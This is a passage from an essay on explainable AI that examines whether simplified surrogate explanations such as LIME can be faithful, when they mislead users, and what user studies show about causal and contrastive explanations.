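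Fleisher applies this to LIME, a popular method for explaining single answers. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the network on them, and fits a linear equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The equation indicates which features of the input mattered most.

A simplified explanation of the XOR network can be exact for some inputs and wrong for others, so people who use it need to know where it applies. Suppose the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and someone asks about (0.2, 0.3), where the output is 0.5. Near that input, the network follows y = x1 + x2 exactly. The equation leaves out h2, which is 0 whenever the inputs total 1 or less. But for (1, 1) the equation gives 2, while the network outputs 0. The output for (0.8, 0.7) is also 0.5, but the local equation there is y = 2 - x1 - x2, so raising x1 lowers the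 output.

More complex networks are harder to approximate, even locally. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fidelity of linear surrogates fell steeply as networks became more complex, while surrogates using a more flexible type of tree stayed more faithful.

It is less clear whether idealization requires giving up factivity. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, thinks it does, and draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls idealized models "felicitous falsehoods". In Páez's examples, a man who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring doesn't understand why his house burned down, but an engineer who uses Newton's physics to explain why a bridge collapsed understands the collapse, even though Newton's physics is strictly false.

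Some philosophers require only the central claims of an explanation to be true. This handles both cases, because the man is wrong about the cause, while the engineer's error is too small to affect the bridge. Similarly, although it is false that gas molecules don't interact, a careful physicist takes from the law the true claim that their interactions barely change the pressure here. If people read surrogates this way, we can keep factivity as a requirement on their conclusions.

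### When a simplification misleads

Fleisher shows only that a surrogate can be useful even if it is partly false, and concedes that current methods often disagree about which features mattered. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) asks how to tell a successful idealization from a deceptive explanation.

Sullivan compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution from a Dutch health institute. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. As a result, farms got too much of the blame. The model thus distorted what people wanted to know, whereas the gas law's simplification hardly affects the answer.

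Sullivan proposes several tests for surrogates. One, called "map", requires the surrogate to give the same answer as the network for every input. This seems too strict, because the gas law would fail it at high pressure. Sullivan also considers requiring agreement only with high probability, but suspects that even 80% may be too low.

In another test, "elimination", a researcher removes the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, and the network's answer must stay the same. Fleisher describes a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. To check this for one picture, a researcher could cover the animal and see whether the network still answered "wolf". This test is better because it changes the network's input, though the result may depend on what replaces the covered pixels.

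Agreement alone can't show which features a program uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that a surrogate can agree with a program every time and still mislead people. Suppose a bank's program refuses loans to one ethnic group, and the members of that group are the only applicants from a certain district. A surrogate that refuses everyone from the district would always agree with the program, but it would hide the real reason. Changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity but not the address would expose the difference.

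Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested this on people. They built a bail-decision program that used race and gender, and a surrogate that left both out and cited factors such as previous jail time. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the program if they saw the surrogate instead of the program's actual rules.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS, found that the surrogate depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

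Even a true statement can mislead someone about the reason for a decision. A bank might tell a woman that she would have received a loan if she had paid off her debts. That could be true and useful to her even if her gender counted against her more than the debts did. Sullivan thinks such advice is legitimate as long as the bank makes clear that it is not explaining how the program decided. Explanations can also mislead when nobody intends them to. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) traces some misleading explanations to technical limits, people's biases and the priorities of organizations.

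### Understanding as an ability

Páez proposes that researchers stop looking for true explanations of opaque networks and aim for understanding, which people show through what they can do. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth knows why it is warming, but can't say how a huge volcanic eruption would affect the temperature. A person who understands the subject can answer such "what if" questions and estimate what will happen next. Similarly, a subway map distorts distances but shows the right lines, stations and connections, so travelers can use it to plan a route.

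Truth still matters when the aim is understanding. People use a surrogate to predict what a network will do, and a surrogate that is false about something those predictions depend on will lead to mistakes.

The test has to match what the person wants to understand. Someone who has memorized the XOR table can predict the output for all four inputs, but can't say what would happen if h2 were stuck at 0. Páez similarly argues that people learn patterns from tools that let them change an input and watch the output, but have little reason to expect those patterns to hold under new conditions. Someone who has watched the wolf classifier get ten pictures right will expect it to get the next one right, while someone who knows that it relies on snow can predict that it will probably fail on a wolf standing on grass.

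An explanation also has to be short enough to use. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe a proposal to choose the explanation with the lowest total cost:

```
cost = disagreement with the network + w * size of the explanation
```

Suppose one tree has 12 questions and disagrees with the network on 6% of inputs, while another has 100 questions and disagrees on 2%. Each question adds a penalty of w to the disagreement rate. If w is 0.001, the totals are 0.072 and 0.12, so the short tree is better. If w is 0.0001, they are 0.0612 and 0.03, so the long one is better. Schuster and Boge say that the right balance depends on the situation. An engineer looking for a fault needs more detail, while a user deciding whether to trust an answer would generally prefer something shorter. But the explanations users prefer may not help them notice a wrong answer, so researchers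 have to test the explanations on people.

### Do people want scientific explanations?

Tuckey and colleagues assumed that explanations with a scientific structure would put ordinary users at ease. Tim Miller's survey, which they cite, gives reasons to doubt this. Miller describes everyday explanations as selective, contrastive and social. People mention one or two causes out of many, and they usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They explain things in conversation, taking into account what the other person already knows.

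The digit classifier's answers would be much more useful if users could ask for a contrast, such as why it chose 7 rather than 4. If a neuron in layer 1 adds 3 to the scores for both digits, it doesn't help explain the choice and can be left out. If another adds 2 to the score for 7 and subtracts 1 from the score for 4, it accounts for 3 points of the difference. Users of Tuckey and colleagues' program can ask why a characteristic has its value or ask about a link between two entities, but they can't ask why the value is one thing rather than another.

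Saliency maps can fail for the same reason. Rudin shows two maps for one picture of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other with the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost identical, so neither helps explain why the label was husky rather than flute.

The program does better on Miller's social criterion, since users can ask follow-up questions. But it doesn't adapt to what they already know, so an engineer and a child would get the same first answer. Páez cites a related complaint by Miller and colleagues that AI researchers often design explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users.

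Psychologists have also compared explanations by mechanism with explanations by purpose. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed, and also because its owner wanted to wake up at seven. According to research that Páez cites, people often favor explanations by purpose and seem to find them less demanding. The program's links between neurons all explain by mechanism, so this research is evidence against assuming that they will feel natural, though they may still suit some users. Páez warns against relying on purpose alone, because knowing what a network is for doesn't help someone work out why it failed.

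### What experiments on users have found

Madumal, Miller and colleagues tested causal explanations in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (2020). They had 120 people watch an AI agent play StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies. Participants received explanations of its behavior, predicted what it would do next, and rated the explanations and their trust in the agent. Explanations drawn from a causal model led to better predictions than the alternatives tested.

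This is encouraging for causal explanations, but less so for the kind Tuckey and colleagues propose. The causal model described how actions affect the game, not how the agent's network calculated its choice. For example, it described how building barracks leads to more soldiers and then to more destroyed enemies. Participants learned about goals and consequences, which are closer to what people use in everyday explanations than neurons are.

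The form of an explanation also affects how well people can use it. Páez describes a 2011 study in which 51 business students used simple surrogates to answer questions about credit scoring. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with decision trees or lists of rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite a 2018 study in which people found it harder to work out a program's answers correctly from longer explanations.

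Explanations don't always help people make decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two experiments in which people classified texts with help from an AI system. All three types of explanation improved people's decisions when they had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, but the explanations were not effective when people judged whether a text was positive or negative. The analysis suggests this was because the explanations for the second task contained little useful information that people weren't already using.

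These experiments measured how well people judged the texts, not how well they understood the AI system. An explanation that highlights suspicious phrases could help someone spot a fake review without helping them predict when the system will be wrong.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which also deals with fake reviews, warns that explanations faithful to a system's inner workings can still seem opaque or arbitrary to users. Users found explanations shaped by human habits more useful and persuasive, but such explanations may have little to do with what the system did. Persuasive explanations can also do harm. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to trust explanations too much, and they showed in a user study that even explanations that follow the field's recommended practices can be deceptive.

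A direct test of Tuckey and colleagues' assumption would therefore need to measure more than whether users feel at ease. Researchers could give one group the Tuckey team's program and another group short contrastive explanations of the same digit classifier, then ask both groups to predict the classifier's answers on new images, including some it gets wrong.
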